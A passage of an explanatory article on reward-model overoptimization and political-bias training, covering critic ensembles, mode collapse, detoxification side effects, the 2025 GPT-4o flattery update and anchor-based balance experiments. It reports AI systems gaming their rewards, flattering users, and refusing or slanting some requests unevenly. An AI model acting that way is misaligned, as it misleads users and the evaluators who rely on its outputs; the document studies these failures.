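|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 2.5 |
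| Lowest score | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 |

The average is still higher for the first answer, so one faulty critic can skew the result. The other two rules are more cautious and score the second answer higher.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules with five critics trained on the same data. A gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers reversed a quarter of them to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling, the two cautious rules showed no overshoot with up to 12,500 samples, while the average overshot when the labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than a single critic's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

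Overshoot was harder to restrain in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01), which did not noticeably reduce quality. With a single critic, β had to be 20 times as large to eliminate overshoot, and quality fell considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion using human preferences. They trained five versions of a language model from scratch and turned each into five critics. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar text, but two critics from different versions disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. The disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of them. Critics built from the same version shared more errors. When critics chose summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-n, a single critic's picks beat the untuned model's summaries 85.3% of the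 time. Five critics from one version raised this to 87.3%, and five from different versions raised it to 90%.

Some faults survived even with the most varied group of critics. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant used a list format, but roughly half of the assistant's answers did after training. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer possible errors. All five critics scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

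The studies' results probably differ because they measured true quality differently. Coste's gold model was a language model like the critics and may have shared some of their weaknesses. If they all scored lists too highly, an answer full of lists would also have raised the gold score and would not have counted as overshoot. Eisenstein's team checked the text itself for such habits, so its result is the better guide to what a reader would notice.

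For toxicity, this is a reason to choose critics trained on different data. Adding Detoxify to Perspective would probably leave many shared errors in place, since both derive from Jigsaw's data. A language model used as a judge has different faults, such as oversensitivity to the word "you". A text that scores well with both kinds of critic is less likely to have done so because of one critic's quirk.

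Running several critics also takes more compute than running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that need less, in which the critics share most of their network or a trainer averages the weights of several critics into one. Yang and colleagues instead had a single critic estimate its uncertainty about each text, and subtracted a penalty that grew with the uncertainty. This helped in best-of-n sampling, the only setting in which they tested it. All these designs depend on the critics scoring bad text differently, or on one critic being uncertain about it, so they miss confident mistakes that the critics share.

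### Fresh labels

A critic trained on the original model's writing becomes less reliable as the policy's writing changes. A trainer can pause, have people label the policy's new output, and train a new critic on it. Under the reinforcement learning curve, splitting training into k equal stages this way adds b·d·ln k to the final gain.

With the invented constants from the first table, a trainer who went to d = 15 with one critic would gain 2.4 points and already be past the peak. Three stages of d = 5, each with a new critic, would gain 1.89 points each, or 5.7 in total. This is a prediction, not an experimental result. It relies on assumptions Gao and colleagues had to make, that each new critic starts out as good as the first and that the distances add up. Fresh labels also don't reduce ordinary random error.

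The 2019 experiments give some direct evidence. Labelers preferred summaries from a policy trained with fresh labels to those from a policy trained without them 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% of the time for news articles, though both policies used the same number of labels. The sentiment policy gained nothing from fresh labels, perhaps because it had not moved far enough for its critic to become unreliable.

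Collecting labels during training also caused problems. According to OpenAI, labels had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to check them, and the team often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be better to collect a batch of labels, train a critic, fine-tune the policy against it, and only then collect more.

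### Every story ends in a wedding

The best-known anecdote about a sentiment reward is an approximate account published by a researcher who heard it from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the 2019 experiments. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a GPT model too long on a reward for positive sentiment. The team tried only openings from fiction, and whatever the opening, the model's story ended at a wedding party. The plot usually got there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began a new one about a wedding.

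The wedding stories differ from the gibberish in the earlier examples, because a wedding is a happy event and each story might have pleased a labeler. The problem appears only across many stories. A critic scores one text at a time, so the thousandth wedding scores as high as the first. Sentiment also depends so little on the prompt that one kind of ending can score highest for every story. A reward for answering the user's question is less prone to this, because different questions need different answers.

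With a weak KL penalty, even a small difference in reward greatly changes the odds between two outputs. If weddings score one point higher than the next-happiest ending, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a wedding over that ending by about 22,000.

Ordinary chat models show a milder form of this narrowing. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, collected ten reader reviews of each of 742 books from Goodreads and had language models write reviews of the same books. A classifier labeled each review positive or negative. The table gives the share of books for which all ten reviews were positive (an average above 0.95).

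| Who wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, before fine-tuning | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 after imitating example conversations) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (after reinforcement learning) | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

A single GPT-4 review might seem reasonable, but GPT-4's reviews would be almost useless for deciding which of the 742 books to read. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person lowered its figure from 82.1% to 58.1%. Making its word choices more random also helped, but at the most random setting only about half of its reviews were coherent. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

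People disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes the narrowing. In 2022, users noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave oddly uniform answers. When they asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while an untuned model's answers were spread fairly evenly. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated samples, not with reinforcement learning, as many people had assumed. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning for the next version, text-davinci-003, which did not strongly favor 97. On some prompts, the untuned model gave the least varied answers.

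Others replied that these tests measured the wrong kind of variety, since a model can vary its wording freely and still end every story with the same wedding. They pointed to ChatGPT's poems, which kept rhyming even when users asked for unrhymed verse.

The book reviews don't show whether reinforcement learning causes the uniform positivity. Vicuna was trained without it and was still far more uniformly positive than the model it started from. But the conversations Vicuna imitated came from ChatGPT, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so Vicuna may have picked up the positivity from those. In principle, any method that favors high-scoring text narrows a model's output, including training on best-of-n winners. Reinforcement learning may differ only in narrowing it further.

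Ziegler and colleagues note that the KL penalty partly serves as a bonus for variety, so it addresses lost variety more directly than it addresses the critic's errors. Capping the reward also helps, because a text about a wedding and a text about a bowl of soup can then get the same reward if both reach the cap. A developer can then compare the results with a human benchmark, such as the spread of opinions in readers' reviews, instead of assuming that more positive text is better.

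### Harmless text that disappears too

Training against toxicity also removes text that the critic mistakes for toxic. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and its African American English equivalent at 95%, a difference of 5.7 in log odds. If a trainer used those log odds as a penalty with β = 1, the best policy would write the African American English version about 300 times less often, relative to the first sentence, than the original model did. Even at β = 5, the best policy would write that version about three times less often.

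In 2021, research teams led by Albert Xu and Johannes Welbl both found this kind of damage in detoxified language models, which had become worse at handling text that mentions minority groups and text in African American English. Most of the methods they tested filtered the training data or steered the model's word choices, so the problem does not depend on reinforcement learning. Xu's team traced it to accidental patterns in toxicity datasets, where certain dialects and identity terms often appear in text labeled "toxic".

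Welbl's team also found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still scored as highly toxic. Such disagreement should become more common as toxic output becomes rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. If a fifth of a model's output is toxic, about 17% of the flags are mistakes. Once training has reduced the toxic share to 1%, about 84% are mistakes, so the reward then mostly penalizes harmless text, though the falling toxicity score still looks like progress.

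Whole topics may also become less common. In the book reviews, a group of themes with keywords such as "rob" and "kill" came up much less often in a chat model's reviews than in readers' reviews, though someone choosing a crime novel would presumably want to know about them. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran think training on human preferences is the likely cause of the difference, but they did not isolate its effect.

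The KL penalty offers little protection here, because rare text contributes little to an average. If 1% of a model's output is in some dialect, and training removes all of it and leaves everything else in proportion, the divergence is only 0.01 nats. A developer has to check for this kind of removal directly, for example by collecting harmless text by and about each group and comparing the probability the model assigns to it before and after training.

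The more basic remedy is a less biased critic, like the one Faal and colleagues trained. Stopping training early also helps. The arithmetic above suggests stopping when people review a sample of the texts the critic still flags and find most of them harmless.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Even a perfect critic does not help if it measures the wrong thing. One example is a bug in the 2019 sentiment experiments that reversed the reward and made the model write only sexually explicit text. According to OpenAI, a reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent.

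None of the remedies so far would have prevented this. If there had been five critics, all five would have had the wrong sign. Fresh labels would have trained a new critic to predict more accurately which texts people hated, and the policy would have written more of them. The KL penalty is meant to preserve fluency, but fluency made the result worse.

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when the run was over. They suggest borrowing an idea from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, a labeler who saw one obscene story after another could have stopped the training. A program could also halt the run automatically, for instance when an independent critic's scores drop sharply.

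Most wrong rewards are less obvious, because people like the results at first. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more flattering. The model praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

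A user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery is reporting a real preference, so predicting thumbs-ups more accurately would have made the flattery worse. The labelers who rewarded copied summaries in 2019 posed a similar problem, and OpenAI suggested asking a less ambiguous question. Instead of choosing the better of two summaries, a labeler could describe what is wrong with one, or correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault matters more may still agree that both faults are real.

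Another remedy is to multiply the reward by a score for something it leaves out. For example, the reward for a customer-service bot's answer could be the product of two scores from 0 to 1, one for cheerfulness and one for solving the customer's problem.

| Answer | Cheerful | Solves the problem | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted, but no help | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Somewhat friendly, some help | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
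| Friendly and helpful | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.63 |

If the reward adds a sentiment score to a usefulness score, the bot can make up for a useless answer by being more cheerful. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because a usefulness score of zero makes the whole reward zero. Phan and colleagues multiply scores this way in political training. But the usefulness score is also a proxy, and if it is mistakenly zero, a good answer earns no reward.

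Rubrics extend the same idea to many criteria, but they can still reward the wrong thing. Under the rubric for Marta's story, the flat line *Marta felt hopeful, and everything went well for her* scores 5 out of 5, the same as the sentence about the soup. A policy could learn to attach that line to any story. If the developer added a criterion for vivid detail, the policy might learn to mention a smell in every paragraph.

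Judges also have biases. Lambert says one typical sign that a policy is exploiting its reward is long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful. Correcting for length does not reliably solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and divergence, but the models still overshot, possibly more than before.

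## Experiments that train political stance

GPT-2 often continued political prompts in a liberal direction, even when the prompt suggested a conservative one. For example, when a prompt described Amy as a Republican and began a sentence about how she would vote, the model continued with "vote for Hillary". *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning to reduce this kind of bias.

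The experiments used two critics. One relied on lists of 250 typically liberal and 250 typically conservative words, and gave the most reward to words that were far in meaning from both lists and equally far from each. The other was a classifier, trained on about 120,000 articles from outlets such as CNN, Fox News and Breitbart, that estimated whether a passage came from a liberal or a conservative outlet. Its reward, which was highest when the classifier was evenly split, is an early example of a peaked reward. It was the negative logarithm of the probability of the more likely side: 0.69 at an even split, 0.11 when the classifier was 90% sure and 0.01 when it was 99% sure.

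Both critics reduced bias according to the researchers' measures and human judges, and the text stayed readable. But the measures compared what the model wrote about one group of places or people with what it wrote about all of them, so a model that wrote equally liberal text about every state would have counted as unbiased. The classifier's midpoint was also ambiguous, because a passage rated 50% could be either a weather report or a balanced account of an election. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reduces political bias in several languages without fine-tuning, by changing the model's internal activations as it writes.

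In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda deliberately trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used posts from Reddit for the left and from Truth Social for the right. A larger model discarded unsuitable posts, turned each remaining one into a question, and wrote one answer that fit the ideology and one that opposed it. The researchers then trained the small models to prefer the first answer, using a method that needs no separate reward model. About 2,800 answer pairs for the right, 2,300 for the left and a single graphics processor were enough for the training.

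GPT-4 scored the results from 0 (left) to 20 (right), and the scores moved in the intended direction. The test used only five prompts, two of them identical. The training also changed more than opinions. In one right-leaning pair, the preferred answer turned to Fox News and Breitbart for reliable information, while the rejected one recommended cross-checking several outlets and using fact-checking websites.

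It is therefore cheap to push a small model left or right. Moving it by a chosen amount without changing anything else is harder.

### A constitution with adjustable weights

Gaebler and colleagues tried to do this with their 329-item rubric. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 divided the constitution into sections and wrote the items, each with a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale and notes for the grader. Over several rounds of revision, the researchers split items that mixed different behaviors. For example, they split one item on political balance into two, one measuring how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and the other how fully it develops right-leaning ones. Many of the items concern situations that rarely arose in the experiments. The researchers kept the 89 items whose scores varied enough to tell answers apart or whose weights they planned to change.

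To set a starting weight for each item, they had the model they were going to fine-tune read the whole constitution and rank candidate answers, nine for each political question. The model also scored every answer on the 89 items. They then used a statistical procedure to find the weights that best predicted the rankings from the scores. If one answer's weighted total is 1 point higher than another's, the procedure predicts that the model is 2.7 times as likely to rank it first.

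To change the political lean, the researchers added one term to this fitted reward:

R = r + (λ/2) · s · (C − L)

Here r is the fitted reward, C and L are the scores for conservative and liberal argument, and s is the standard deviation of r across candidate answers. A positive coefficient λ (lambda) raises the weight on conservative argument and lowers the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and a negative λ does the opposite. The table uses invented scores, with s = 1.

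| Answer | L | C | R at λ = 0 | R at λ = 0.3 | R at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly liberal | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 0.5 |
| Develops both sides | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mostly conservative | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.45 | 2.5 |

Only the top-scoring answer becomes a training text. In this example, that is the liberal answer at λ = 0, the two-sided one at λ = 0.3 and the conservative one at λ = 1. The added term keeps rising as answers become more conservative, so it isn't highest for balanced answers. A developer who wants balance has to train several versions and measure which is most balanced.

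The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics, such as "What do you think about stricter gun control?" They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B on 1,000 questions from 18 of the topics and kept the other seven topics for testing. They set λ to values from −3 to 3, and also to infinite values, where the political scores decide the winner and everything else only breaks ties. Sampling the same model repeatedly gave answers that were too similar, so the researchers instructed each model to write varied ones, for example with a modest argument for the left and a strong one for the right.

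After fine-tuning, each model answered new questions without those instructions. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, estimated, on a scale from −3 to +3, whether liberals or conservatives would like each answer more. All three models moved to the right as λ rose. Fine-tuning on a thousand questions and varying only λ gave these small models about as wide a range of political leans as the existing commercial and open models that the researchers tested for comparison. The Gemma and Qwen versions reached or passed both ends of that range.

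The shift carried over to the seven topics left out of training, which included abortion, guns, race, and climate and energy. The models evidently learned a general lean, not just 18 separate positions. This helps developers who can't cover every topic in training, but correcting a lean on taxes may also change the answers on abortion, even if those needed no correction.

Changing a model's political lean had little effect on how much it helped with harmful requests, but raising the weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, particularly Gemma when λ was set strongly toward conservative argument. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions stayed broadly stable, though Qwen and GPT-OSS generally followed instructions less well than before fine-tuning. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences between neighboring settings may be due to chance.

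### An incentive to flatter

The fitted weights also revealed a mistake in Gemma's rankings. Under the constitution, Claude should not be sycophantic, meaning it should not bend its judgment toward what the user wants to hear. Gemma was given the constitution when it ranked answers, but it still favored sycophantic ones enough to give sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Nobody could have found this incentive by looking at the weights of an ordinary reward model.

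The researchers replaced it with a penalty for shifting toward the user's opinion. They also penalized shifting away from it, so that a model couldn't do well by contradicting everyone. They then had each model rate the same text out of five twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, even for argumentative writing, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader's scores were noisy.

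The same kind of mistake could affect political lean, where it would be harder to recognize. Sycophancy clearly should not have a positive weight, but the constitution doesn't specify how much weight liberal and conservative arguments should have relative to each other. Even when the researchers forced every other item's weight to have the right sign, they left these two free. Setting λ = 0 is therefore not neutral, because it keeps whatever lean the model showed when it ranked the answers.

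Another of their experiments suggests that a rubric would not filter out such a lean. The researchers added gender stereotypes to the rankings for a job-recommendation task. Ordinary reward models passed the stereotypes on to the fine-tuned models, but the rubric mostly blocked them. Its discrimination item records only that two people were treated differently, not which of them benefited. The two political items do record which side benefits, so a political slant in the rankings could pass into the weights.

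### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues worked on covert political bias, their term for a slant that shows up only when someone compares answers to parallel requests. In their main example, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, and it listed ten kinds of harm, including covered-up abuse and colonialism. When they asked it to criticize Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack", criticized particular laws and movements, and stressed how diverse Muslims are.

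Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five different phrasings, which gives 1,000 pairs of answers. Two scores summarize them:

- **Sentiment consistency.** A judge reads both answers in a pair and rates the difference in treatment as 0 (no bias), 1 (slight) or 2 (frequent). It has a list of 38 techniques to look for, such as writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it.
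- **Helpfulness consistency.** A judge rates each answer separately as 0 (unhelpful), 1 (partly helpful) or 2 (helpful).

The researchers report both scores as percentages, and higher is better. They use two because a model can do well on either one with a simple strategy that does badly on the other. If it hedges on everything, it treats both sides alike but helps neither. If it adopts the prompt's side, it is helpful, but according to Phan and colleagues its answers are manipulative and score poorly on sentiment consistency.

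The second shortcut could work, since a model could be equally one-sided for both sides, and one of Phan and colleagues' results suggests that it sometimes does. When told outright to argue for a position, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% on sentiment consistency and 99.5% on helpfulness consistency, higher than the model they trained. When the prompt was only "Tell me how good" or how bad something was, its sentiment consistency fell to 18%.

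### Two judges and two anchors

The training prompts came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which the researchers narrowed to about 500 topics with clear left and right sides in American or Western politics. Half of the roughly 1,000 prompts were open-ended, in the form "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, called anchors. The researchers told it to write the left anchor as a secret left-wing activist who seems neutral and makes no incorrect claims, and gave it the same instructions for the right anchor with the sides reversed.

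During training, a judge placed the policy's answer between the two anchors, from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor). It also rated the answer's substance from 0 to 2. The reward multiplied a value for each rating:

| Position between the anchors | No real substance | Vague conclusion | Genuine conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 (as slanted as an anchor) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
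| 2 or 4 (somewhat slanted) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 (balanced) | 0 | 4 | 12 |

A somewhat slanted answer that reaches a genuine conclusion gets a reward of 6, more than a balanced answer that concludes only that the debate continues. Only answers that are balanced and reach a genuine conclusion can get the top reward.

Each of the other 500 prompts named a position, policy, movement or person from one side and asked how good or bad it was. A helpfulness judge scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the program converted the scores to rewards between −4 and 2. A refusal earned −2. Answers earned the full 2 points if they did what the prompt asked, gave specific evidence and dealt with strong objections in a measured tone. The researchers mixed both sets of prompts in one GRPO run, so the model lost reward if it learned to hedge on the directed prompts or to spin on the open-ended ones.

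Training raised Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 20.9% to 61.5% on sentiment consistency and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness consistency. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the larger models in the comparison, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The larger models were leading models in the spring of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced most of them.

The improvement is large, but 61.5% is still far from even treatment. It corresponds to an average bias rating of about 0.8, close to what "slight" bias in every pair would give. One of the five test phrasings was also used in training, but this probably didn't inflate the result much, since sentiment consistency was between 52% and 67% for every phrasing.

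Helpfulness consistency has a misleading name. It is meant to reveal slant, but it is the average helpfulness of all the answers, so it does not measure whether the two sides get equal help. A model that fully helps the left and refuses the right scores 50%, as does a model that partly helps both. An average near 100% leaves little room for unequal help, but a score in the middle of the scale can hide a slant.

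The judge's scores also depend on a particular view of helpfulness, because it marks answers down for long caveats or for discussing opposing views at length. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly instructs Claude to end one-sided content with opposing perspectives. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 those instructions, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can't replace training, but some of the fall in helpfulness consistency may only reflect the judge penalizing caveats that Anthropic asks for.

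### Effects outside the training task

Phan and colleagues tried Qwen on three very different tests, on which the training should have had little effect if it had only taught the model to satisfy a particular judge. On one of them, Anthropic's even-handedness benchmark, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%.

In another test, the model chose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, and its choices showed how it traded one group's lives against another's. Before training, they implied that one white life was worth about 38 lives from another racial group, taking the geometric mean of the ratios. After training, the typical ratio was about 3. The typical ratio for political groups compared with moderates fell from about 28 to about 5. No training prompt required the model to value lives, so the effect went beyond the wording of political answers. The model's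 opinions about well-known public figures changed less.

The third test had the model choose between US policy proposals and placed it on an axis with American politicians. Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the center but still on the left. The politicians' positions are rough because they came from a language model imitating each one.

### Is the midpoint neutral?

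Training toward the midpoint between two texts corrects a political lean only if the texts lean equally far in opposite directions. If the left anchor is at −1 and the right anchor at +3, on a scale where 0 is the center, the midpoint is +1. The reward then pushes the policy toward +1, and the judge scores answers there as perfectly balanced.

Phan and colleagues checked whether four models could write usable anchors. Gemini's pairs were clearly distinguishable in 97.6% of cases, and Claude's and Grok's in more than 99%, but 55% of GPT-5.5's pairs were hard or impossible to tell apart. In 1.9% of cases, GPT-5.5 also refused to write the right-wing version or slanted it to the left. The check relied on another language model. It found anchors that leaned the wrong way or hardly at all, but did not test whether the left and right anchors leaned equally far. The researchers acknowledge that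 the trained model inherits any asymmetry, and suggest trying anchors that people write and label.

Even with symmetrical anchors, a developer has to choose the center. Phan and colleagues point out that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus. If 80% of people support a policy, an answer halfway between its supporters and its opponents is far from what most people think. The paper suggests instead training toward the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people deliberate and recommend policy. Earlier work has simulated such an assembly with language models. A simulation would be cheaper than convening a real assembly, but the developer would have to trust its results.

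Gaebler and colleagues don't use anchors, but their scale has a similar problem. The judge gives a 0 when liberals and conservatives would like or dislike an answer about equally, so a refusal that both sides dislike can count as neutral. A developer who wants each answer to make a good case for both sides could raise the weights on liberal and conservative argument together. The rubric allows this, but the experiment only moved the weights in opposite directions.

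Stray's test of equal approval would be a useful check on both methods. People from each side could rate the answers that the judges label balanced. If conservatives liked them much less than liberals did, or if both groups disliked them, the midpoint would be in the wrong place.

### When one side is more accurate

One of Phan and colleagues' 50 pairs is veganism and the carnivore diet, and one of the prompts asks for evidence that each is good. If medical research supports one diet better than the other, a judge looking for unequal treatment may count an accurate account of the evidence as bias. Other pairs combine topics that are even less alike, such as systemic racism with rugged individualism and Karl Marx with Adam Smith, and it is hard to say what equal treatment would mean for either of these.

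The method has some protection against this. Its list of techniques includes false balance, which means presenting a fringe view as equal to a consensus. The anchor instructions also forbid incorrect claims, so in principle the midpoint lies between two accurate texts that emphasize different facts. But the reward doesn't measure accuracy. If the right anchor on climate change stresses uncertainty and the left anchor stresses danger, the halfway answer may express more doubt than the research supports, even if every sentence is true.

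In Gaebler and colleagues' method, accuracy is one of the rubric's criteria and can conflict with the political term. As λ grows, the political term outweighs accuracy more often, and at the infinite settings an inaccurate answer scores higher than an accurate one if it supports the chosen side more strongly. The researchers tested general knowledge after training, but neither study checked whether the political answers became less accurate.

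Rewarding accuracy would not necessarily produce neutrality either. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements, and most of them leaned left. They also tested three public reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three leaned left. In both groups, larger models usually leaned further left, though the public models also differed in their training data. The largest reward model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether the trend continues in the much larger models now used as judges.

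The cause matters for anyone who wants to remove the lean. For one of the four truthfulness datasets, whose facts and falsehoods language models had generated, a very simple program that used only short sequences of words had the same lean, so writing style is a likely explanation there. Style did not explain the lean for the other three. Perhaps the left-leaning statements in the test contained more accurate factual claims, in which case pulling the critic back to the middle would make it somewhat less accurate. Or perhaps they just resembled textbook and encyclopedia writing, which the models had learned to treat as true, and the same correction would remove a bias.

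Phan and colleagues take this result as a sign that developers need to correct political bias after training for truthfulness. That conclusion is more justified for questions of value than for questions of fact. Whether someone prefers higher or lower taxes depends on more than facts, so a truthfulness critic that consistently favors one has probably learned something irrelevant to truthfulness. For climate science, a developer should check whether the favored statements are true before correcting anything.

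### A slanted judge

Both studies rely on language models to recognize slant, and the default answers of several current models please liberals more than conservatives. A judge with the same lean could move the rewarded midpoint in Phan and colleagues' training to the left. The anchors partly protect against this, because the judge compares each answer with two texts and relies less on its own estimate of the center. But Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the anchors and judged the answers, so any slant it fails to recognize could affect both.

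To check the final scores, the researchers had four models from different companies judge the same answers.

| Judge | Sentiment consistency, before and after training | Helpfulness consistency, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% → 61.5% | 51.6% → 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.4% → 56.6% | 45.5% → 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% → 59.8% | 53.8% → 96.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.6% → 45.2% | 32.2% → 87.1% |

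All four judges measured a large improvement and ranked the trained model above the commercial models, so the result doesn't depend on one company's judge. The size of the gain varies, though, and the main figure for sentiment consistency comes from the judge that measured the largest gain. The judges also used the same list of techniques and may have learned similar political assumptions from similar training text, so they could all miss the same kind of slant.

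In Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, the model being trained graded its own candidate answers. If it underrated conservative arguments, a developer could compensate by raising λ until the fine-tuned model was rated neutral. But those ratings came from GPT-5.6 Luna, so any political bias in them would also bias the developer's choice of λ. To detect that bias, people from both political sides would have to rate the answers. Gaebler and colleagues have published their prompts, the models' answers and all 445 fine-tuned versions, so another team could collect these ratings without repeating the training.

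## Measuring political slant after training

A model trained on a judge's scores will usually score well with that judge, whether or not its political answers have become fairer. For example, a model might slant its answers both by using loaded words and by leaving out one side's best evidence. If the judge detects only the loaded words, training removes them and the judge's slant score falls to zero. The omissions remain, and may even grow, because they don't lower the reward. A developer who then tests the model with the same judge will miss the omissions.

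An independent test needs a judge model that took no part in training. It also needs human raters from both political sides, since judge models from different companies may miss the same kinds of slant. The test topics should be new to the model being tested, like the seven that Gaebler and colleagues left out of training. Because a model rarely gives the same answer twice, the tester also needs to measure how much its answers vary by chance. If two answers to one question typically differ by half a point on a slant scale, a half-point change after training may be due to chance.

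### Questionnaires

Many researchers have given language models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". The respondent picks one of four options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and the website returns an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. The test is easy to run, and its scores are easy to compare. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which 25 of 26 models scored in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the compass.

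The scores change easily with how the test is given, though. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, in which models' answers flipped when the test forced them to choose one of its options. The answers also changed when the researchers slightly reworded the prompt or let the models answer freely. Kamal and colleagues gave the test to four small open models with ten different wordings of the instructions. The wording strongly affected the economic scores, while the settings that control how a model picks its words had little effect.

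In their next experiment, they fine-tuned each of the four models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, and ran the questionnaire almost 2,700 times. Fine-tuning on neutral text significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 cases, compared with 13 of 16 for political text. The economic score changed significantly in 11 of 16 cases for both. So if a developer trains a model for balance and its compass score moves, the cause may be fine-tuning in general rather than the political reward. To find out, the developer could fine-tune a second copy on neutral text and compare the two. However, the models in this experiment were small, and with so many test runs, a statistically significant change can still be slight.

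The website keeps its scoring rule secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting monopolies, affects neither. With so few economic statements, each has a larger effect on its score. Moving from one extreme option to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points for a social statement. If a model answered at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a score of −2 from a single run is weak evidence of a lean.

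The same study ran the test in 300 configurations per model, varying the language, wording, answer format and order of the options. Most of its eight models still leaned left and libertarian on average, so the lean is probably real for those models, but their exact coordinates depend heavily on how the researchers asked. The test also dates from 2001, and its center may not match the political center of any country today.

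Asking models directly about specific disputes doesn't make their answers much more consistent. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about each of 24 issues in five ways, for example by adding an argument for the other side or translating the question. The model's stance stayed the same across all five versions in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

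### Paired prompts

Questionnaires measure a model's stated opinions, but most users want help with a task. Anthropic tests for slant in this kind of help with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests range from persuasive essays to funny stories, and the two in each pair cover the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model treated both requests equally. A model fails the pair if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other. The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused.

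In November 2025, four of the six models in the comparison passed between 94% and 97% of pairs, while GPT-5 passed 89% and Llama 4 passed 66%. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that three newer Claude models scored 99%. The site also ran 36 pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed two Claude models on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a model that passes all of them could still have a true failure rate of about 8%.

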